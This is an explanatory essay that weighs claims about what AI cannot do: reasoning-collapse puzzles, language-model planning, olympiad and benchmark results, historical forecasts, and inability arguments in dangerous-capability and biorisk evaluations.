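
Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across the river. Most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and the same boat, so the failure was specific to those models. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also overgeneralised, in the opposite direction. Their abstract says that reasoning models "effortlessly solve" puzzles with over 100 pairs, but they tested only one model, on up to 100 pairs.

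### One mistake in a thousand

Short prompts don't remove the need to get hundreds of moves right in a row. The formula that Dziri and colleagues used for mistakes in multiplication applies here too, with each of the 2ⁿ − 1 moves as a step. It gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
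| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would usually solve the puzzle with eight disks and almost never with twelve, even though its accuracy per move is the same. The fall looks sudden on a chart because every extra disk doubles the number of moves. For the same reason, large improvements look small. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model make about ten times as many moves before making a mistake, which is only enough for three more disks.

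So a collapse can happen with no change in ability per step. The figures from Apple's experiments suggest that this was only part of the explanation. If the first mistake with eight disks typically comes at around move 40, the model is getting roughly one move in 40 wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 46%), but Claude was almost perfect with five. Its error rate per move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

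Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance as the explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At the usual temperature, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. Lowering the temperature to zero made it collapse at eight. Randomness was evidently not the main problem, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong, so mistakes could still have accumulated. In Blocks World, the same change moved the collapse from 30 blocks to 4. The puzzle size at which a model fails can therefore depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the puzzle.

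The finding about supplied algorithms is ambiguous too. If the models could already produce the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes carrying it out, supplying the method would not help. The algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping required the models to search for the solution by trying each possible move and going back when they got stuck, which can take far more work than writing the solution down.

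The explanations so far cover different failures:

| Failure | Does the answer fit? | Could occasional mistakes explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | No | Yes, but failure was certain anyway |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 12 disks | Yes | Largely, if mistakes become more frequent in larger puzzles |
| River Crossing, 6 or more pairs, boat for three | There is no answer | No |
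| River Crossing, 3 pairs, 11 moves | Yes | No |
| Checker Jumping, 4 of each colour, 24 moves | Yes | No |

The last two rows are the best evidence for Apple's side. A model that solves an 11-move puzzle only 5% of the time gets nearly one move in four wrong. That is too many to be occasional mistakes in a familiar routine, so the models probably had trouble working out what to do. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, but they did not test this.

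Nobody has established why the chains of thought became shorter near the collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop when they asked a model for a few moves at a time, and interpreted it as the model implicitly recognising that the task was beyond it. When they had two copies of the model work together, the copies kept using many tokens but still failed, so longer chains of thought would not necessarily have helped.

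### Can a model follow a plan for long?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that people had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They reason that a model that makes dozens of correct moves before failing presumably has a correct plan and makes a mistake while carrying it out. To study execution alone, they designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The researchers then name one word after another, and the model has to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

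Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns.

The error rate also rose as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong totals in the model's earlier answers. The more wrong totals the context contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, even though each update was scored separately from earlier errors. Because the experiment changed the earlier answers directly, it established that errors in them were one cause of the rise. It is unclear how far this explains what happened to Apple's reasoning models, because Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, and Apple's models made their mistakes within a single long answer rather than over many turns.

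They also measured how many steps a model could do in one answer while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures don't translate directly into disks, because numbers can be added in any order, which makes addition easier to split up than the Tower of Hanoi. But they show that the length at which a model fails varies widely, even between models released within months of each other.

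*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The disks had random labels instead of numbers in order of size, so that models could not recite a memorized solution, and the task was to write the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, as Apple had found, and the curve fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. This supports the explanation that accumulated errors cause the collapse, although a good fit is weaker evidence than an experiment that tests whether removing the errors prevents it.

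### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, came close to doing that experiment. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. For each move:

1. The system starts a fresh request that contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else.
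2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking until one reply is three votes ahead of every other, and makes that move.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the right one wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

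1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is about 99.9%. With a lead of two votes, it would be about 35%. With no voting, it would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong in both. A few moves were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away long replies helped, because replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

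Before attempting the million moves, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on single moves, without voting, and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. This result matters more to the argument about Apple's paper than the million moves do. The model with the lowest error rate was o3-mini, which had collapsed in Apple's tests. So when a model is given the position and a strategy and has to make only one move, that move is not much harder in a large puzzle than in a small one.

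Gemini also received the position and a short request in the Spanish experiments, and it still failed at eight disks. But it had to make several moves per request, and the prompt was close to Apple's standard one, which contains no strategy. Apple did supply a strategy in one experiment, but it was a recursive procedure that requires the model to keep track of many unfinished steps at once. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study tested them separately. Voting is unlikely to be the main one, because a model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the eight-disk puzzle in about three out of four attempts without it.

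### Retests in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on the Tower of Hanoi without splitting it up. All of them reliably solved the two easiest levels. At the fourth level, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, but every other model collapsed. In a water-jug puzzle, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and no model passed the fifth. The collapse still occurred, but for some models only on larger puzzles. *LEAD* (2026), a study of why long reasoning doesn't recover from mistakes, includes prompts that give the model a position partway through the puzzle and tell it not to solve the rest.

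### Does needing help count as a limitation?

Shojaee and colleagues anticipate the objection that models could use tools. They compare it to a student's complaint about having to do integrals by hand when software can do them instantly. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands. The researchers also doubt that a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps can be trusted to write complex programs or coordinate several tools.

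The sceptics are right that the models in these experiments had considerable help. In the million-move system, people chose the strategy, decided what counted as one step, and designed the voting. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not the insight needed to find a method. They also present their result as something a single model working alone could not have done. This limit matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised on a long job, whatever causes it.

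But being unreliable over a thousand steps is a different problem from being unable to reason, and it has different remedies. Computers also lose and flip bits all the time, as Meyerson and colleagues point out, and engineers use error correction to deal with this. The analogy works for the Tower of Hanoi, where each move has one right answer and a simple rule for finding it. It is much weaker for a task such as River Crossing with five pairs, where the hard part is finding the plan and voting would not help if most of the votes were wrong.

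Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which the models also decide how to split up the task, and report promising preliminary results on multiplying long numbers. But there are well-known ways to split up a multiplication. Success on problems for which nobody has supplied a method would be much stronger evidence against the sceptics' view than another million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

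## How well have claims that AI cannot do something held up?

Claims about what AI could not do at the time of writing were often right but soon out of date. Claims that a whole method could never do something have held up less well, at least among the famous ones. The dispute over planning by language models includes both kinds of claim and is unusually well documented, because the same critics have retested models on the same problems since 2022.

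### Can language models plan?

In AI, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tasks for language models, modelled on the puzzles in planning competitions. The best known is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that the Apple team also used. The standard test has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A "mystery" version gives the actions and objects unrelated names but is otherwise identical. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using formal rules.

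Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, claimed that auto-regressive language models, which write one token after another, "cannot, by themselves, do planning". This is a claim about a method, and they had several kinds of evidence for it:

- On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked.
- GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld problems but at most 4% of the renamed ones, which suggested that it was recalling similar plans instead of working them out.
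- Further training and chain-of-thought prompts made little difference.
- GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it checked its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Like the theorems about transformers, the argument holds for a single token but not for a whole chain of thought. They dismissed that objection in a footnote, arguing that chain-of-thought prompts change the original question. Their experiments were better evidence, but showed only that the remedies people had tried so far had failed.

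OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported a large improvement:

| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three to five blocks | 63% | 98% |
| The same problems, renamed | 4% | 53% |
| Renamed with random strings | 0% | 37% |
| Recognising that a problem has no solution | About 0% | 27% |

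On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24%. It cost about $42 per hundred problems. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems at almost no cost, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

Valmeekam and colleagues maintained their original claim by classifying o1 as a "large reasoning model", which they considered fundamentally different from a language model. This was partly a guess, because OpenAI had not published how o1 worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose design anyone could inspect. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek's ordinary model and still writes one token at a time, but DeepSeek had trained it further by rewarding correct answers. The claim still holds if "language model" is defined to exclude R1, but someone reading "LLMs can't plan" would be unlikely to guess that the models only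 lacked a kind of training.

Soon afterwards, the same group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) described the new models as much better but still fallible sources of candidate plans, which a separate program should check.

### Language models against classical planners

By mid-2025 the results were mixed. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward on five kinds of puzzle and found the models strong but inconsistent.

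Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, then ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. A revised version from 2026 gives these numbers of solved tasks:

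| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The results with random names also count against the idea that the models only recall plans. Gemini's chain of thought shows that it recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names, so memory may have helped with those. But on the other four, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the normal names.

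Gemini's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less secure. Gemini was 36 tasks ahead in two domains, one about making sandwiches for children with allergies and the other about collecting spanners. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156, so a different choice of domains could have reversed the order.

Some models have also nearly solved the older benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% or more on each of four sets of PlanBench problems without any planning software. GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 is the worse planner. The models may have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered, though this is a guess. Grading also added some uncertainty,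 because GPT-5 mini was the judge and its scores varied by 6 to 10 points when it regraded the same GPT-5.4 answers.

Reasoning can make a large difference to a model's score. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a planning benchmark in the Bangla language, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% with reasoning. No model that answered without reasoning scored more than 30.9%, and most of them scored lower than they would have by calling every problem unsolvable.

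### A new limit at 25 moves

Claims about the method continued after these results began to appear. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It reduced the puzzle to a straight corridor with one box, solved by moving in one direction the right number of times. Accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Planning software helped only modestly, and the paper suggested that the models might have "inherent architectural limitations".

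Monti and colleagues had tested DeepSeek-R1 and several OpenAI models, with the OpenAI models set to medium reasoning effort and limited to 32,768 tokens. La Malfa and colleagues then tried the longest corridors, of 90 to 100 squares, on GPT-5 again and on Google's Gemini models, which the earlier tests had not included. GPT-5 solved 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78%. If every move is equally likely to go wrong and a solution takes 95 moves, those scores correspond to error rates of about 1.1% and 0.26% per move. Both models are transformers, so the transformer architecture does not impose a limit anywhere near 25 moves.

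### From under 5% to a gold medal

A similar change happened much faster with mathematical proofs. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues published *Proof or Bluff?*, which tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad. They ran the test shortly after the contest, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Human experts graded the full proofs, whereas most earlier benchmarks had checked only the final answers. Every model in the paper's first version scored below 5% on average.

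Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning, which was a fair assessment. They soon added the newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro to their evaluation, and it scored about 25%. In July they tested publicly available models on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 31%, which was not enough for a bronze medal.

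Within days, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced scores of 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers, so its result was a company claim, although it published the proofs for others to check. Both companies used experimental systems that were not yet public, so the team that had reported 31% could not have tested them.

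Better ways of using the models explain part of the jump. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems. They graded the answers themselves, and at first gave the model small hints on two problems. Even so, the model could evidently do better than its low July score when used differently.

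Company claims have since become harder to compare with official results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on that year's US olympiad. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

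### Low scores at launch

A low score on a new benchmark is not a claim that AI will never do better. Designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark that models have already solved is of little use. Readers can still mistake the first score for a limit. Three recent examples changed very quickly:

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | Under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 |
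| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest tier, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Faults in the test may therefore explain some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%. The 97.6% score also warrants some caution because OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra achieved it, paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of its problems.

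GPT-6 Astra got both later ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day. The scores differed because the tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can see and remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one is still evidence of what the model can do with suitable help.

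### Does fixing the examples fix the weakness?

Gary Marcus has published lists of errors by language models for years. In 2020 he asked GPT-2 where his clothes were if he had left them at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up, and the answer was his mother's house. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar errors by GPT-3. In one, somebody pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation of the story the person is dead.

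In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's examples on newer models and reported that the models answered most of them correctly. He predicted that such mistakes would keep disappearing as models got larger. Marcus replied that fixing particular examples did not fix the underlying weakness. He said the companies could have trained their models on corrected answers, and similar questions might still cause errors.

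Marcus was right that old examples make a poor test once they are famous. But he could use the same reply to dismiss any number of successes unless he also says what would count as fixing the weakness. A fair test would use new questions of the same kind, written by someone who has not first searched for ones the model gets wrong. If the error rate on those questions keeps falling, the weakness is getting smaller, even if people can still find striking mistakes.

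Marcus's deeper, more specific claim is that neural networks work well on examples similar to their training data and badly outside that range. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article about the Apple puzzles, he traces this claim to a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the neural networks of the time could not. Transformers' trouble multiplying numbers longer than those they trained on fits the claim. Gemini's success on planning tasks with random names fits it less well, although one can always argue about what counts as similar.

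Marcus has also made claims with dates. In 2022 he predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to do five things:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

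He agreed that he would be wrong if AI managed three of them. The last prediction looks the most doubtful now that OpenAI's manuscripts include many computer-checkable proofs, though "arbitrary" sets a high standard. His prediction about the cook is probably the safest, because an AI cook would need a robot with good hands as well as a good language model.

### Which claims still stand?

Some of the criticism of planning has survived. Kokel (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, reported that nearly all the models tested scored below 65% on most of a set of questions about planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the same questions to see whether planning is a single ability. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a model with two abilities better than a model with one. One is working out what an action does immediately. The other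 is reasoning about all possible plans, for example whether a situation can ever arise, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. The chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question in each respect, and σ is the S-shaped curve from back-propagation. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, being good at one hardly makes up for being bad at the other. If they are 95% and 10%, the model answers correctly only 9.5% of the time.

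Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. Prompts that explicitly asked models to reason about all possible plans helped some models and hurt others. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial models. The models also sometimes failed to use information they had. Huang and colleagues found that a simple probe trained on the models' internal activity could classify answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments.

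Models also still fail on large enough problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 fell to about the level of guessing on logical proofs that required looking 300 or more steps ahead. Newer models may get further, but any system that can write only a limited amount will fail at some size.

The critics' point about guarantees has held up best. A language model may return an invalid plan, but a classical planner that follows its rules correctly will not. Corrêa and colleagues needed a separate program to check which of the models' plans worked, and they knew of no method using only a language model that guarantees the shortest plan. They acknowledged that the models used far more computing power than the planners, which often took only seconds on one processor.

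### Dreyfus and his opponents

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best-known early critics of AI, was right about a good deal. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he compared the field to alchemy. He argued that its early successes would not extend very far, because people rely on context and intuition that programs following explicit rules lack. He also remarked there that no chess program could play even at amateur level. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him, which delighted his opponents. But his remark was about the programs of 1965, and he had not said that no program could ever win.

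*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares Dreyfus's criticism with four other well-known predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Its organisers thought ten scientists could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues judged that any reasonable person at the time would have trusted the proposal more than Dreyfus, because it came from leading experts and he was an outsider, but the proposal proved wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus very perceptive. They think his criticism might have helped the field if he had been less hostile.

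Dreyfus did not get everything right. The title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, is much broader than his evidence, which concerned rule-based programs. Today's language models learn from examples how to use context, without anyone writing down the rules. His success is also a single case, which Armstrong and colleagues chose because it was famous.

Optimists of that period may have been less extreme than people remember. For the Open Philanthropy Project, a funding organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up the original sources of many early forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained obvious errors. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the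 same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Other forecasts were as wrong as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found Dreyfus convincing at the time, but said he couldn't be confident of this.

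### Optimists and pessimists now

Driverless cars are the standard modern example of failed optimism. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, but no company had close to a million such cars. The pessimists were also partly wrong, since people were by then paying for a service that some had called impossible.

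Forecasts of AI test results have often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

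These two records are compatible. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, and a company can make many attempts to improve its score. A driverless taxi service has to deal with rare events, regulators and passengers, and one serious accident can stop it. The same people may therefore underestimate AI's next benchmark score and overestimate its next product. Neither record is a reliable general rule for whether to believe sceptics.

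### Which claims do people remember?

Refuted claims make better stories than correct ones. Suppose experts make 100 claims that AI cannot do something, and 30 turn out to be wrong. If people retell 80% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the correct ones, they will remember 24 wrong claims and 7 correct ones. About 77% of the remembered claims will be wrong, compared with 30% of all the claims made.

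Some of the refutations people remember are also doubtful. In 1960 the information scientist Mortimer Taube wrote that machines cannot play chess any more than they can play football. He meant that a machine does not see the board or enjoy the game as a person does, though people now quote his statement as a failed prediction. His argument was weak, since a blind person can play chess, but a machine that chooses excellent moves does not refute it.

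A claim that AI will never do something can also be proved wrong on any day, but observation alone can never prove it right. The share of such claims that have failed can therefore only rise over time. One advantage of a claim with a date, like Marcus's predictions for 2029, is that it can be proved right.

Nobody seems to have counted these claims systematically. The closest work is an earlier collection by Armstrong and Sotala of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which showed no convergence on a date and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. But these were mostly forecasts that AI would succeed. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in one such collection also came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

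The planning, proof and benchmark cases have the same problem, because they are well known partly for how dramatically the results changed. They show that confident claims about a method can fail within a year or two, but not how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to draw a random sample of claims from one year's papers, record the scope of each claim, and only then check whether it held up.

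## What follows when a failed test concerns a dangerous ability?

When an AI system fails a test of a dangerous ability, its developer can cite the failure as evidence of safety. For example, a company might argue that it can safely release a language model because the model did not help people plan a biological attack. This reasoning has the same weaknesses as a claim that AI cannot plan or translate, but mistakes can do more harm. A developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may make it available to millions of people, and nobody can withdraw the model if its weights have been published.

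### What an inability argument needs

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and inability is the simplest of four ways to make one. A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm, that the system behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

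Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to build a weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about the relevant science. To get from failure on those tasks to a safe model, one has to assume several things:

- A model that could help with the real plan would also succeed at the proxy tasks.
- The testers thought of roughly the same plans as a determined attacker would.
- Their elicitation, including further training on the tasks, brought out what the model can do.
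- The model will not gain the ability later, through more training, better tools or what it learns in use.

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it once, but can show that the model lacks it only if all four assumptions hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that they all hold (0.9⁴). That is uncomfortably low given that Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, even though a false assumption wouldn't necessarily lead to one.

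Their remedy is a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a task, a better prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous. GPT-2 is so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that it hardly matters how well the testers elicited its abilities. But the margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments later.

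### Two studies from January 2024

The early studies of biological risk were much too small to support the argument that AI lacks a dangerous ability. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND Corporation exercise in which 12 teams of three played attackers. In each of four invented scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model, and one had a different language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

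Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get √(9 × 1) = 3, not the 5 that an ordinary average would give. On average, teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and none of the plans looked likely to succeed.

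With four teams in each condition, only a very large effect could have shown up clearly. Some teams also had trouble getting past the models' safety features, so the researchers added a team with a lot of experience of language models (Walsh, 2024). Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. One team is weak evidence, and its members were also good at reading the scientific literature on language models, but the result suggests that the original teams may not have shown what the models could do.

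Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what current language models could help with. They said they had not measured how far beyond, so they could not claim a margin of safety. Walsh quotes a broader conclusion from the report and its press release, that language models add nothing to the danger of a non-state actor carrying out such an attack. Mouton was more careful in a comment that DailyAI reproduced, saying that the failure of today's models did not rule out success by future ones.

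OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved the model. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 higher for the students.

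OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and not statistically significant, but the lack of significance depended on its choice of statistical method. Someone who makes many comparisons will probably find a significant difference by luck. With 50 independent comparisons, no real effects and the usual 5% cut-off, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons a p-value must be below 0.1% to count as significant. OpenAI applied the correction, but admitted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

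Marcus, who had become one of the best-known critics of language models by listing their errors, objected that the correction was inappropriate. The study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, so there was no reason to adjust the results as if there were many. He also pointed out that a null result from groups of 25 could not show that GPT-4 was harmless. This warning is consistent with his low opinion of language models, since an unreliable assistant can still be useful to an expert who spots its mistakes.

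Marcus is right about the correction, at least for the main question, but he gives some of the other figures too much weight. He notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better biologists could have come out ahead on every one. He also stresses that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time.

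OpenAI largely anticipated the broader criticism. It wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas for dangerous abilities a false negative could be much more harmful. It also acknowledged that five-hour sessions without tools might understate what people could do with GPT-4, and that finding information is not enough to make a weapon. The news summary *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* nevertheless described the model as posing "negligible additional risk".

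### 153 novices in a laboratory

Both of those studies judged written answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people do the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together model how someone could produce a virus. Nobody gave them technical instruction, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

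The main outcome was completing three central tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

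Other measurements mostly favoured the language models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a language model and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

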